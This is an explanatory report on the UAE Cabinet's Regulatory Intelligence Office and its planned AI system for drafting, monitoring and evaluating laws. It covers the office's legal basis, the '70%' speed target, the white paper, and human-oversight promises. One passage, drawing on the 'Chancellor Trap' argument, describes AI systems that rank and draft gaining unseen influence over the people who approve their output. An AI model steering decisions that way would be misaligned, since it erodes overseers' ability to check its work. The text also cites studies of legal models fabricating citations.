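# The UAE Regulatory Intelligence Office: its founding in April 2025 and its official mandate

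## What did the UAE Cabinet approve in April 2025, and where does the office sit?

The Regulatory Intelligence Office is part of the General Secretariat of the Cabinet in the federal government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates. The General Secretariat prepares Cabinet business and helps finalise draft laws. The office is responsible for designing and managing the Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem, an AI system for preparing, reviewing and updating laws. The Cabinet approved both the office and the system on 14 April 2025. Nineteen months later the system was still in development. According to *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a report in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan on 20 November, the government hoped to open it in 2027 to federal and local government bodies, legislators and legal specialists.

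### The meeting of 14 April 2025

The UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, who is also its vice president and rules Dubai, chaired the meeting at Qasr Al Watan, the presidential palace in Abu Dhabi, and announced the results. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the official English account of the meeting (the Cabinet readout), puts lawmaking first in a long agenda that also includes 44 international agreements, corporate tax registrations, housing loans and a count of trees planted.

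The Cabinet approved the launch of the system, which the government billed as a world first and expects to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. As part of the same initiative, it approved an office under the General Secretariat to lead the system's design, implementation and coordination, in partnership with federal and local authorities and private companies. The readout lists no other task for the office.

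Under the Constitution the Cabinet deliberates in private, so the public relies on the government's readout to learn what happened. The Arabic version of the readout covers this subject at greater length. The financial news site Argaam published it the same day under the title *إطلاق منظومة تشريعية ذكية لتطوير التشريعات والقوانين الاتحادية*. In it, the office's job is to "design and manage" the system. This is a little stronger than the English because it makes the office the system's long-term operator, while the English wording could also describe a project team that disbands after launch.

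### How a federal law is made

The Constitution assigns federal lawmaking to a small number of institutions, and the office is not one of them. In the official English text, UAE Legislation's *The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates*, the ordinary route runs as follows:

1. The Cabinet prepares a draft law and submits it to the Federal National Council, the federal assembly.
2. The Federal National Council debates the draft and may approve, amend or reject it. It has 40 members. Abu Dhabi and Dubai hold eight seats each, and every emirate chooses its members by whatever method it likes.
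3. The Cabinet submits the draft to the President for approval, and the President forwards it to the Federal Supreme Council.
4. The Federal Supreme Council, which consists of the rulers of the seven emirates, ratifies the draft. On matters of substance this takes at least five of the seven votes, and Abu Dhabi and Dubai must both be among them.
5. The President signs and issues the law. The government publishes it in the Official Gazette within two weeks, and it takes effect one month after publication unless the law itself sets another date.

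The assembly can amend or reject a draft law, but the President and the Supreme Council can override it. If the assembly rejects a draft, or amends it in a way that the President or the Supreme Council will not accept, either of them may send it back. If the assembly insists on its position, the President may issue the law once the Supreme Council has ratified it. When a law is needed while the assembly is not in session, the Cabinet can take the draft directly to the Supreme Council and the President, and inform the assembly at its next meeting.

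A decree-law is a faster way to legislate. Article 113 allows the President and the Cabinet to issue one together when the matter is urgent and the Supreme Council is in recess. They must submit it to the Supreme Council within a week. If the Supreme Council approves it, it remains law and the Federal National Council is only notified. If the Supreme Council rejects it, it loses its force, though the Supreme Council may uphold its effects for the period when it applied.

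The Cabinet also issues the regulations needed to carry out federal laws. These regulations may not amend or suspend the laws or exempt particular people from them. Much of what businesses and residents deal with day to day is probably set by regulations rather than statutes.

Articles 120 and 121 of the Constitution reserve many subjects to the federation, including foreign affairs, defence, education, public health, nationality, labour relations, company law, and the main criminal, civil and commercial codes. Each emirate makes its own laws on everything else. Under the Constitution, the emirates should harmonise their legislation as far as possible, but the Cabinet cannot rewrite a local law for them. If a federal authority thinks a local law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, it can refer the law to the Federal Supreme Court, whose judgment binds everyone. If the court finds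 a conflict, the emirate must correct it.

The Cabinet wants the system to cover both federal and local laws. A federal office can gather and compare local laws and suggest changes, but only the emirate concerned can make those changes. The cooperation with local authorities mentioned in the readout is therefore a practical need as well as a courtesy.

### What it means to sit in the General Secretariat

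The Constitution requires the Cabinet to have a general secretariat. Its duties come from UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law No. (11) of 2007* (2007), itself a decree-law. Article 3 contains thirteen of them. Many are what one would expect of any cabinet office: preparing the agenda, drafting resolutions, following up on their implementation, carrying messages between ministries. Four bear directly on lawmaking:

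- The Secretariat gives legal, administrative and technical support on matters before the Cabinet, with recommendations.
- It contributes to preparing draft laws in their final form, and handles the constitutional steps that lead to their issue.
- It drafts federal decrees and the Cabinet's regulatory decisions.
- It prepares and distributes the Official Gazette.

So the office joined a Secretariat that had been drafting legislation for at least seventeen years. The Secretariat also had much of the source material. It built and runs UAE Legislation, the government's online database of laws, which holds the most important federal legislation since the federation was founded in 1971, according to the *UAE Legislation* page on the open-data portal Bayanat.

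None of the Secretariat's thirteen duties gives it the power to enact laws. It may propose draft laws on its own initiative only where they concern its own functions. On everything else it assists the Cabinet, which itself needs the President and the rulers to enact a law. An office inside the Secretariat could not inherit a lawmaking power that the Secretariat lacks, and neither version of the readout mentions a new one. The office is still well placed to influence legislation, because draft laws pass through the Secretariat before they are final, and a unit that supplies research, wording and lists of gaps at that stage can influence a text a great deal without having a vote.

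The decree-law also helps to explain how the Cabinet could create the office so quietly. The last of the thirteen duties covers any other task that the Cabinet or the Prime Minister assigns, and Article 4 lets the minister who heads the Secretariat issue its organisational structure. On a plain reading, then, the Cabinet could assign the Secretariat the job of building the system, and the minister could add the office to its structure, without a new statute. This assumes that the 2007 text still holds. In July 2026, the copy on the government's database carried no note of an amendment, and no amending law has surfaced. The text is out of date in places, however. It gives the minister's title as Minister of State for Cabinet Affairs, but by 2020 the title was Minister of Cabinet Affairs.

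### The overhaul that came before

The government presented the system as the next stage of work that people had already done. In the Arabic readout, it said that more than 80% of federal laws had been updated in the previous four years and called this the country's biggest legislative transformation. By January 2026, the figure had risen to 90% of federal legislation, according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), an official statement from the World Economic Forum in Davos.

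Both figures come from the government, and neither came with a list of the laws concerned or a definition of "updated", which could mean anything from changing a clause to replacing a whole law. The base may also have changed, from "laws" in April 2025 to "legislation" in January 2026, so the difference between the figures is not a reliable measure of nine months' progress. If the first figure is roughly right, the UAE's drafters were able to revise most of the federal statute book in four years, before the office existed.

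On 12 May 2025, the Secretariat introduced the project to more than 120 leaders from federal and local government and gave its reasons for building the system. According to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), the number of regulations had risen sharply, some were redundant or overlapped, and keeping track of them all had become extremely hard. A large and fast revision may well have added to that burden, though the Secretariat did not make the connection.

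### Name, leadership and legal basis

The office's Arabic name is *maktab al-dhaka al-tashri'i* (مكتب الذكاء التشريعي), literally "Legislative Intelligence Office". This describes its work better than the English name does, because the project covers statutes as well as regulations. *Tashri'i* is the ordinary adjective for legislation, whereas "regulatory" suggests the rules that agencies write for banks or telephone companies. *Dhaka* is the word for "intelligence" in the Arabic term for "artificial intelligence", and does not refer to spying here.

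English descriptions of where the office sits in the government vary. Sheikh Mohammed spoke of an office "within the Cabinet", the readout places it "under" the General Secretariat, and the Secretariat's account of the May session describes it as "affiliated with" the Secretariat, which could suggest a separate, more independent body. The Arabic readout more clearly places the office *in* the General Secretariat.

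Maryam bint Ahmed Al Hammadi, a Minister of State, is Secretary-General of the Cabinet. Under the 2007 decree-law, the minister for Cabinet affairs formally heads the Secretariat, while the Secretary-General helps to manage it and directly supervises its work. The President appoints the Secretary-General by federal decree. Al Hammadi has become the public voice of the project. She spoke about the system in Davos in January 2026 and at Dubai Future Week that November, the occasion for the Al Bayan report. The office itself does not appear in either account.

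Who runs the office day to day is unknown. As of early December 2026 no named head, founding resolution, budget or staff count had surfaced in public. These gaps do not all mean the same thing:

- **The head.** At the same meeting the Cabinet restructured the Emirates Council for Balanced Development, a body for regional projects, and published the names of its chairman and eleven other members. It could have named a head for the office and did not. Perhaps it had not yet chosen one.
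- **The resolution.** The Arabic readout has no number for the decision that created the office, but it has none for that day's new tax and space resolutions either. The missing number is therefore weak evidence. The missing text is a more serious gap, because an office's exact powers would normally be there.
- **The budget.** The Secretariat receives its money through the finance ministry, and Article 7 of the 2007 decree-law exempts its spending from external financial control. If the office's costs sit inside the Secretariat's budget, as seems likely, there may never be a separate public figure.

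Some government offices have their own published founding law. The President created the UAE Government Media Office through *Federal Decree by Law No. (7) of 2020* (UAE Legislation, 2020). No such text has appeared for the Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is consistent with it being an internal unit based on a Cabinet decision and the Secretariat's existing powers. This is an inference from the 2007 decree-law, and a published resolution could show it to be wrong.

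### The federal AI authority of June 2026

On 14 June 2026, fourteen months after the meeting at Qasr Al Watan, Sheikh Mohammed announced the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. Readers may easily confuse this much larger body with the Regulatory Intelligence Office, because its remit also includes both AI and legislation. The authority reports directly to the Cabinet, according to *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026) in Gulf News. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications, leads it. It takes over the functions of the Artificial Intelligence Office, the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator, and the Emirates Data Office.

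The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create faster and smarter government* (2026) and the law firm Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) list the same three, with small differences of name. None of these lists includes the Regulatory Intelligence Office. The two English names for the new authority refer to the same body. The official English announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*, omits the word "Federal", but the Arabic name in Emarat Al Youm's *محمد بن راشد* (2026) includes it.

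The authority will propose policies and laws, which according to Ata concern AI and data governance, while the office is building a tool for making law on any subject. The two will probably have to deal with each other. The authority will set standards for data and AI management and ensure compliance across federal bodies, and the office's system will run on government data inside one of those bodies. How they will divide the work is not public.

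According to the Morgan Lewis note, the Emirates Data Office was formally announced but never became fully operational. A UAE government body can evidently exist formally for some time without doing much, so there is reason to look for evidence of the Regulatory Intelligence Office's work beyond the decision that created it.

The Cabinet AI Adviser System, which the Cabinet approved on 2 September 2026, should not count as such a sign. It is a set of 32 AI assistants that will analyse policies, legislation and strategies for ministers. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) described it as an aid to ministers' decisions. It had its own launch and approval, and two months later Al Hammadi still described the office's system as unfinished.

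## What is the office supposed to do?

The office's job is to get the system built and running. The system is supposed to handle the tasks that made the news, such as spotting gaps in the law and drafting amendments. No official description lists writing laws among the duties of the office's staff.

Press reports often conflate the office with the system. The title of Economy Middle East's *UAE launches AI legislative intelligence office to track economic impact of laws* presents one of the system's functions as the office's purpose. Al Khawaldeh's *UAE to become first country to utilise AI in writing laws* (2025), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, describes a "singular body" for putting AI into every stage of lawmaking. *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, is closer to the official text and describes the office as overseeing the initiative.

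The mix-up may have started with Sheikh Mohammed's statement. In the version that Dubai Media Office published, he tasked the office with bringing all federal and local laws together and connecting them to court rulings, procedures and public services. He then turned to "the new system", which would track the effects of laws and suggest updates. The two descriptions are consistent, since collecting and connecting the laws is part of building the system, but a reporter reading quickly could easily take the whole passage as a description of the office.

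The office will have done its job if government bodies have a working system they can use. Whether that system improves any law depends largely on others outside the office, such as the ministries that supply the data and the drafters who accept or reject the suggestions.

### The planned cycle

The government has described the system in the two readouts of April 2025, a briefing for officials that May, a white paper in January 2026 and a speech by Al Hammadi in November 2026. Together they cover a cycle of six stages.

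The office's work starts with a database of federal and local laws, court rulings, and government procedures and services. The office should use it to map how these connect, producing what the Secretariat called a "smart legislative map" at the May briefing. A drafter who wanted to change a rule on trade licences, for example, could look up the local laws, judgments and application procedures that depend on it. The Secretariat already had a database of the main federal laws. Adding the local laws and linking everything together is probably harder, because many different authorities hold the material. By November 2026 Al Hammadi had added the public's views as another input.

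In the second stage, monitoring, the system is to follow legislation around the world in real time and assess what is relevant to the UAE. Sheikh Mohammed also wanted links to leading research centres abroad, so that the government could adapt foreign policies and practices to local circumstances. In the Arabic readout, as published by Argaam, the system is also to monitor changes within the UAE and assess what global changes mean for the country's laws.

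Next, the system looks for faults in the existing law. The English readout mentions gaps and inconsistencies, and the white paper adds redundancies. Software is unlikely to be equally good at finding all three. A program can compare two rules that contradict or repeat each other, because both are in the text. A gap is a missing rule, and someone must have a view of what the law ought to cover before calling it a fault. The Arabic readout partly allows for this, stating that the system will *support* decisions about which areas need regulation.

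The system produces proposals from these findings. Sheikh Mohammed said it would regularly suggest updates. The Arabic readout describes amendments based on data and international practice, as well as tools for writing the text. Al Hammadi gave a more concrete description in November 2026, when he said the system would propose drafts and specialists would review them, according to Al Bayan.

The fifth stage, simulation, is missing from both readouts. The Secretariat introduced it at the May briefing, proposing to use large government datasets and advanced analytics to simulate the effects of a draft regulation before issuing it. This may be the most ambitious part of the plan. Simulating a higher licence fee, for instance, requires an assumption about how many firms would pay, close or move elsewhere, and past data may be a poor guide if the rule is new. Officials have not described a method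 or explained how they would check the forecasts.

Once a law is in force, the system is to track its enforcement and measure its impact, using live data from government systems. Sheikh Mohammed wanted to see the effect on people and the economy every day. The results then inform the next round of proposals. *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* (Al Ahdal, 2025), a lawyer's reading of the initiative, described this as turning lawmaking into an iterative cycle.

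The government has been inconsistent about how far this last stage goes. UAE Legislation reported that, at the May briefing, the Secretariat spoke of "immediately enforcing" laws through a direct connection to government databases, to achieve compliance automatically. That goes much further than tracking, since it could mean, for example, blocking late applicants for licence renewal rather than only counting them. In Al Bayan's account of the November 2026 speech, Al Hammadi mentioned only following enforcement and assessing impact. The government may have narrowed the plan, or she may just have been summarising it.

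### What the Arabic readout adds

The two readouts of 14 April 2025 agree on the database, the monitoring, the search for gaps and the 70% target, but the Arabic one goes further on several points.

| Subject | English readout | Arabic readout |
|---|---|---|
| Writing laws | AI tools that reduce time and effort | Tools for drafting, preparing and updating laws in real time |
| Enforcement | Not mentioned | Immediate tracking of enforcement |
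| Discussion of laws | Not mentioned | Interactive platforms for understanding, discussing and developing laws |
| AI agents | Not mentioned | Legislative researcher, legislative editor and legislative overseer |
| Economic aim | Not mentioned | Investment and talent for a new "legislative intelligence" sector |

The line about agents is the hardest addition to interpret. The government planned to design new *waza'if* in legislation, supported by AI and using the concept of agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. *Waza'if* can mean "jobs" or "functions", so the legislative researcher could be a program that does research or a person who directs such a program. The readout has no description of duties for any of the three. The overseer's role is especially unclear because the Arabic word, *raqib*, could refer to checking drafts or to monitoring how people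 apply the finished law.

Later statements include both jobs for people and work done by AI. In January 2026 the government wrote of "hybrid" roles that combine law and technology, and Al Hammadi talked in Davos about preparing legal professionals for them. In November she described agentic AI doing the linking, monitoring and drafting itself. Perhaps the plan always included both, with a human editor working alongside an editing program.

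The platforms would be for *al-ma'niyyin*, "those concerned", which might mean the general public or only the organisations that a law affects. The government promised that they could take part in discussing and developing laws "with full transparency", which would be a notable change if it reached ordinary residents. The English readout does not include this promise.

The phrase "updating laws in real time" could also mislead. The tools might update a draft within minutes of a court ruling, but a federal law already in force would still change only through the constitutional procedure.

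The Secretariat widened the plan at the May briefing, telling the officials that it expected the system to unify how legislative bodies across the country work, as well as supply decision-makers with analytical reports. Unifying this work concerned the local officials most directly, because each emirate has its own legislative bodies and drafting habits. A shared database is easier to build if they all structure their laws in the same way. The Secretariat also promised to use a secure data structure that complies with the UAE's data protection laws.

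### "Up to 70 percent"

The most quoted promise about the system is that it will speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. This could mean two things, with quite different results.

Suppose a law takes ten months to make. If the system cuts the *time* by 70%, the law takes three months, which means working at more than three times the old speed. If it raises the *speed* by 70%, people do 1.7 times as much work in a month, so the law takes 10 ÷ 1.7, or about 5.9 months, a cut in time of only 41%.

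The English readout says the system will "accelerate the legislative process by up to 70 percent", and the Arabic verb also means to speed up. But the English sentence also mentions reducing the time and effort the work requires, which points towards a cut of up to 70% in time rather than an increase in speed of that size. Telecom Review's *UAE approves AI powered legislative ecosystem to transform lawmaking* gives the figure as a reduction of up to 70% in the time required. Akin Gump kept the official wording.

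At the May briefing, the Secretariat described a legislative cycle that shrinks "from months to weeks". It did not connect this with the 70% figure. If "weeks" means eight weeks at most, a 70% cut in time would reach that from about 27 weeks, or six months, while a 70% rise in speed would reach it only from about 14 weeks, or a little over three months. The phrase therefore fits a 70% cut in time better, unless federal laws already take only about three months. Neither version of the 70% would bring the ten-month law close to eight weeks.

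It is also unclear which part of the process the figure covers. The Arabic readout applies it to the cycle of issuing legislation, while the English one lists research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. AI may well shorten research and drafting, but it is less clear that it can shorten the Federal National Council's debates or ratification by the rulers. A 70% cut for the whole process is possible only if at least 70% of the time now goes on work that the system can shorten. If debate and ratification took four of the ten months, for example, doing everything else instantly would cut the total by only 60%. If the government meant only the drafting stage, the target would be easier to reach but would matter less.

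The government could clear up most of this by publishing how long a typical federal law takes now, what start and end points it uses to measure that time, and which laws it counted. As of early December 2026, no such figures or measured results had surfaced. The words "up to" weaken the promise further, since one short amendment passed 70% faster would technically satisfy it. Al Hammadi repeated the 70% figure in November 2026, still as a target, and it is best read as an ambition rather than a forecast that anyone can check.

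### The white paper and the digital twin

The fullest description of the system is the white paper *The UAE: Shaping the Future of Regulatory Intelligence*, which the government launched on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), the General Secretariat developed the paper with Presight, an AI and data analytics firm, and PwC, a professional services firm.

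Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* lists four authors: Asma Al Nabouda, Director of the Regulatory Intelligence Office; Xiaodong Zhou, Presight's chief technology officer; and Lachlan Roos and Alex Rosenrauch of PwC. Al Nabouda is therefore the office's publicly named head, although the Cabinet did not announce one when it created the office.

The list of authors also helps identify the "private sector" partners that the readouts left unnamed. PwC's role goes beyond the paper. Hani Ashkar, its senior partner in the Middle East, called the firm the "strategic partner" and described it as contributing to the system's design. Presight's role is less clear. It describes the model as the product of a partnership with the government, but names no software, contract or delivery date (Presight, 2026). Both firms have a commercial interest in the idea,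 so their praise is weak evidence that the project will work. PwC's *Designing AI-Enabled Regulation for the Governments of the Future* recommends the paper to governments around the world as a reference point, and advertises the firm's legal technology service on the same page.

The white paper centres on the Unified Regulatory Digital Twin. In engineering, a digital twin is a computer model of a physical object, such as a jet engine, that is kept up to date with live data. Engineers can test a change on the model before they touch the engine. The white paper applies this idea to a country's laws. *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the paper's definition of the twin as "a real-time, virtual mirror of the UAE's entire regulatory system".

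The scope is wider, or at least more explicit, than in the readouts. The twin would include the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, two financial free zones with their own commercial laws and courts. Different parts of a company's business in the UAE can fall under federal law, the law of an emirate and the rules of a free zone, so a search that left out the zones would often give an incomplete answer.

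The twin would hold all this material in machine-readable form, so that software can work with the content of a rule instead of just displaying the page. According to Pinsent Masons, users could describe a situation and ask which laws apply, or ask how a law that policymakers are considering would interact with existing ones. The second use would help drafters more, because they could find a conflict while it is still easy to fix. The system could also produce drafts, within limits that people set.

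After a law takes effect, the twin would compare the law's results with defined metrics. If the results were poor, policymakers could issue "targeted guidance" or make "local adjustments" to the law. Guidance can be a sensible first response because it may solve a problem without new legal text. The choice of metrics would matter a lot. If officials measured a licensing law by how quickly permits were issued, the twin could show success while the quality of the checks declined. It is not public which metrics officials will use or who will choose them.

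The engineering analogy is imperfect because firms and individuals, unlike an engine, react to a law, argue about what it means and look for ways around it. Courts also reinterpret the text. A model containing every statute and judgment would mirror the written law fairly well, but mirroring how the law operates, which the paper also promises, would require reliable data on behaviour in every area the law covers. The search for conflicts could be useful long before such data exists, but the simulations probably could not.

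According to Pinsent Masons, one of the paper's principles is that the government puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law". That order is reasonable for a government that had just revised most of its federal laws and complained of overlapping rules, but it fits poorly with the publicity of April 2025. The 70% target measures only speed, and no comparable target for coherence has appeared. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at the firm, expects businesses to face faster rule changes and closer, real-time supervision. That could make the law harder to follow even if each text became clearer.

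The paper also includes a glossary meant to give lawyers and technologists a common vocabulary. It describes an "Innovation Loop", a procedure for proposing, evaluating, piloting and deploying new uses of AI in the system. The loop suggests the office expects to add functions one at a time, in which case the first version could be much smaller than the full twin.

### How far the system had got by November 2026

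UAE Legislation introduced the white paper as the UAE's "vision and applied model", although UAE Cabinet reported the same day that, according to Al Hammadi, the government was "currently developing" the system. Ten months later, on 20 November 2026, Al Bayan reported that the system was still being developed.

The aim of opening the system in 2027 and the list of intended users were new in November. The aim did not include a month or a list of the functions that would be ready, and the intended users did not include the general public. The discussion platforms mentioned in the Arabic readout could still be added later, but there is no date for them.

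As of early December 2026, no law had surfaced that the government said was drafted with the system. Al Hammadi's November speech would have been a natural place to name one. She did report practical results from another programme, the Regulations Lab, which tests new technologies that existing rules obstruct or do not cover. Self-driving vehicles had started commercial operation after trials through the lab, and the government was preparing a Cabinet resolution to regulate their use. In Al Bayan's account, she did not connect that resolution with the AI system.

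Drafters in the Secretariat may have tried parts of the system on real texts without announcing it. Governments do not normally publish which software their lawyers use, and the white paper's procedure includes pilots. But this government has publicised the project at every stage since April 2025 and would have had good reason to publicise a first law drafted with the system, so there probably was not one yet.

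## Who decides what becomes law?

People decide what becomes law, and no official text about the project would change that. It is less clear how much of the work before approval the government will leave to the system, and how closely anyone must check its work.

### The official position, from April 2025 to January 2026

At first the government said little about who decides what becomes law. The English readout of April 2025 mentions only a blend of human insight and AI efficiency, which could describe almost any division of labour between people and AI.

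On 7 May 2025 Al Hammadi told a capital markets conference in Dubai that the framework was designed "to define what to regulate, when to regulate, and how to regulate", and above all when to deregulate, according to Khaleej Times (2025). Deciding what to regulate is a large part of political power, and the report does not make clear who would do it. A framework can include the people who run it, so she did not necessarily mean that software would decide.

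The Secretariat was more specific five days later, at its briefing for officials. According to UAE Legislation, it said that human legislators would be responsible for approving and issuing regulations, and that AI was "a supporting tool, not a substitute for human diligence". In the same presentation, it gave AI a role in every stage, from the idea for a law to the measurement of its effects. Its commitment to human responsibility therefore covered only the final steps, where the Constitution already required people.

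The white paper of January 2026 extends human authority, at least in principle, beyond signing laws to the research and drafting that precede them. Under its framework, Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop, AI assists legislators, and people remain the decision-makers at "every critical point from data to decision", in the words of UAE Legislation. The name comes from the engineering term "human in the loop", which describes an automated process that needs a person's decision to continue.

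At Davos that week, Al Hammadi said that responsibility and authority "must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet, and promised due process and full human oversight. Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026) reports that she said on the same panel that AI could advise while the human stayed in command "at this stage". That is a weaker promise than the official "always", but the phrase is the newspaper's paraphrase and so is weak evidence of what she said.

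### What the framework requires

The framework's effect depends on the meaning of "critical point", which the official summary does not define. If the term includes choosing which gap in the law to fix, the framework constrains the system, but if it includes only approving a finished draft, the framework adds little to what the Secretariat said in May 2025.

The summary also does not identify the officials who would sign off at each stage, the records they would keep or the parts of the process they could stop. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, reports that a "duly authorised human" would be in command at each critical point. She writes that this "suggests" the government has in mind audit trails, ethics and risk reviews, authority tied to particular roles, and kill switches that let people shut a system down, but these are her expectations and not official rules. PwC, which helped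 write the white paper, mentions strong safeguards on its own page without describing them.

Al Ahdal, writing three months before the white paper, recommended similar controls: a robust record of approvals, periodic audits for bias under independent oversight, and a written rule making human review compulsory at each gate. The written rule matters because a white paper is not law. As of early December 2026 no such rule had come to light, so an official who approved a draft without reviewing it might be ignoring government policy without breaking any law.

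### The objections of April 2025

About a week after the Cabinet meeting, several researchers gave their first reactions in the Financial Times article *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025). They had few details, and some of their concerns have proved more justified than others.

Rony Medaglia, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, saw an "underlying ambition to basically turn AI into some sort of co-legislator". The Secretariat ruled out giving AI legal power within a month. The official texts do less to rule out influence, because the plan has the system help find problems, write solutions and judge results, work that takes up much of legislators' time.

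Marina De Vos, a computer scientist at Bath University, worried about proposals that make sense to a machine but not in a human society. Officials would answer that specialists review the drafts, as Al Hammadi said in November 2026, and that the Secretariat plans to simulate a law's effects before issuing it. A strange proposal is probably the easiest to stop, since it would have to get past drafters, ministers and, for an ordinary federal law, the assembly and the rulers. A sensible-looking proposal with a side effect nobody thought to look for is more dangerous.

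The researchers also warned about bias from training data. Al Hammadi promised at Davos that the system would work within controls that enhance equality, but the government has not published a test for bias. Because the system will compare UAE law with foreign practice, a model trained mainly on the laws of a few large countries could treat their approach as normal and report a deliberate UAE choice as a gap.

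Officials have answered the worry that users will not understand how the AI reaches its results with a general promise of transparency. Al Ahdal adds that the UAE's 2024 AI charter provides an ethical foundation for transparency and accountability in government. The promise would be useful if it let a reviewer open every law, judgment and dataset behind a suggestion. An explanation written by the model would be worth less, because it may not match how the model arrived at the suggestion.

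### How reliable is legal AI in 2026?

Vincent Straub, a researcher at Oxford, told the Financial Times that AI models "continue to hallucinate", meaning that they present false statements as fact, and concluded, "We can't trust them." He was talking about the models of early 2025. The government again points to human review in response. This objection is the easiest to test, but the government has not published an error rate or an accuracy target for the system.

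In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 US legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or went by another name. The false citation rate fell from about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best release of mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. They did not count real cases that failed to support the point cited, so the full error rate was probably higher. They did not test models released in 2026, which may do better.

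AI can help with the checking, but not well enough to replace people. In the same study, GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors planted in legal briefs. Its F1 score, which also counts false alarms, was 55.0%, which implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong. It missed about one in six cases where a brief misrepresented a real source.

Connecting a model to a legal database, as the office plans to do, reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial research tools of this kind hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. It also describes a US federal case from October 2026 in which the person who drafted court filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

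Language models are particularly weak on recent changes in the law. In tests on Indian law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that leading models were confident about established contract principles but made confident mistakes about newer statutory changes, such as a set of 2018 amendments. The rate of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7%. Because the UAE recently overhauled its federal law, a general-purpose model has probably learned a good deal of UAE law that is no longer in force. A complete, current database would help if the model relied on it rather than on its training.

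A model can also quote a current rule accurately but apply it to the wrong people. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited source must be genuine and have authority over the specific claim, in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date. This standard is hard to meet in the UAE, which has federal law, seven sets of local law and separate rules in its financial free zones.

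There is less evidence on drafting legislation. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) describes specialised models as impressive at private legal documents, but commercially available ones as still limited at drafting law. The closest study to a test in a legislature is *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which compared six models' reasoning about 15 Romanian legislative changes with the official statements of reasons. The best three models averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for closeness in meaning. Two of them, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored lower for factual alignment, at 4.25 and 4.09. Language models assigned these scores, and explaining a change that legislators have already chosen is easier than deciding whether to make it.

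Straub's warning still applies to unchecked output, but "We can't trust them" is too blunt. A drafter who checks every reference could save a lot of time with a tool that gets more than nine in ten right. No published test of the office's own system had surfaced by early December 2026.

### What a reviewer can and cannot catch

Most of the official replies make the same basic point, that a person decides. The protection this gives depends on what that person can see.

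Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI in court documents, separates errors of commission, such as an invented case or a misquoted statute, from errors of omission, such as a missing authority or fact. A reviewer can look up an invented case or a misquoted statute because it appears in the text. Nothing in the draft points to an omission, so a reviewer can find it only by redoing the work that the tool was supposed to save.

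In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that China's emperors had the final say but could not read everything, so the people who sorted and drafted their papers gained lasting influence. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Niu expects AI that retrieves, ranks and drafts to gain similar influence, because approving a polished text takes less effort than reconstructing the evidence behind it.

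The history is more persuasive here than the statistics. Niu also found that more capable and digitised states had fewer publicly recorded AI failures between 2016 and 2024. These states may hide failures, fix them quietly or have fewer of them.

The Secretariat's human drafters already have this kind of influence. But one system could now select the problem, write the first draft and measure the result, so a single blind spot would affect all three.

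In a hypothetical case, a federal consumer law gives shops 14 days to refund customers for faulty goods. The system detects that the law does not mention online marketplaces, and drafts an amendment that makes them pay the refund within seven days if the seller does not.

| Step | What goes wrong | Could a reviewer catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the gap | The complaints data comes from a phone app, so the system misses a worse problem among people who do not use it | Not from the draft, which contains no trace of the other problem |
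| Foreign comparison | The supporting note relies on a foreign seven-day rule that is no longer in force | Yes, by looking up the current foreign law |
| Wording | The definition of "marketplace" also covers newspaper classified ads | Yes, by reading carefully |
| Search for conflicts | The database lacks a Cabinet regulation that still allows 14 days | Only by knowing the regulation or searching elsewhere |
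| Simulation | The forecast assumes that no marketplace will leave the country | Only if the system shows its assumptions |
| Measuring the result | Refunds arrive faster, but marketplaces reject more claims | Only if someone also counts rejected claims |

A careful reviewer corrects the foreign comparison and the definition, and may reasonably think the review worked. The amendment still goes forward with a hidden conflict and a doubtful forecast, and it addresses the less serious problem. Later, a marketplace company could point out the 14-day regulation if the government consulted it, and a member of the assembly could question the forecast. The people without the app are the least likely to be heard. A year later, the system reports faster refunds and suggests extending the rule to services.

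Human drafters make all of these mistakes too, and software that reads every law could well find a conflicting regulation that a busy lawyer would miss. The system might reduce omissions overall. To find out, the Secretariat could have a team research an occasional amendment without the system and compare the results. It could also show reviewers the gaps the system ranked lower, and have people who had no part in the draft measure the results. Niu recommends making a system's choice of evidence visible and adding deliberate friction before approval. All of this takes time, which a government with a 70% speed target may be reluctant to spend.

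### The trade licence example

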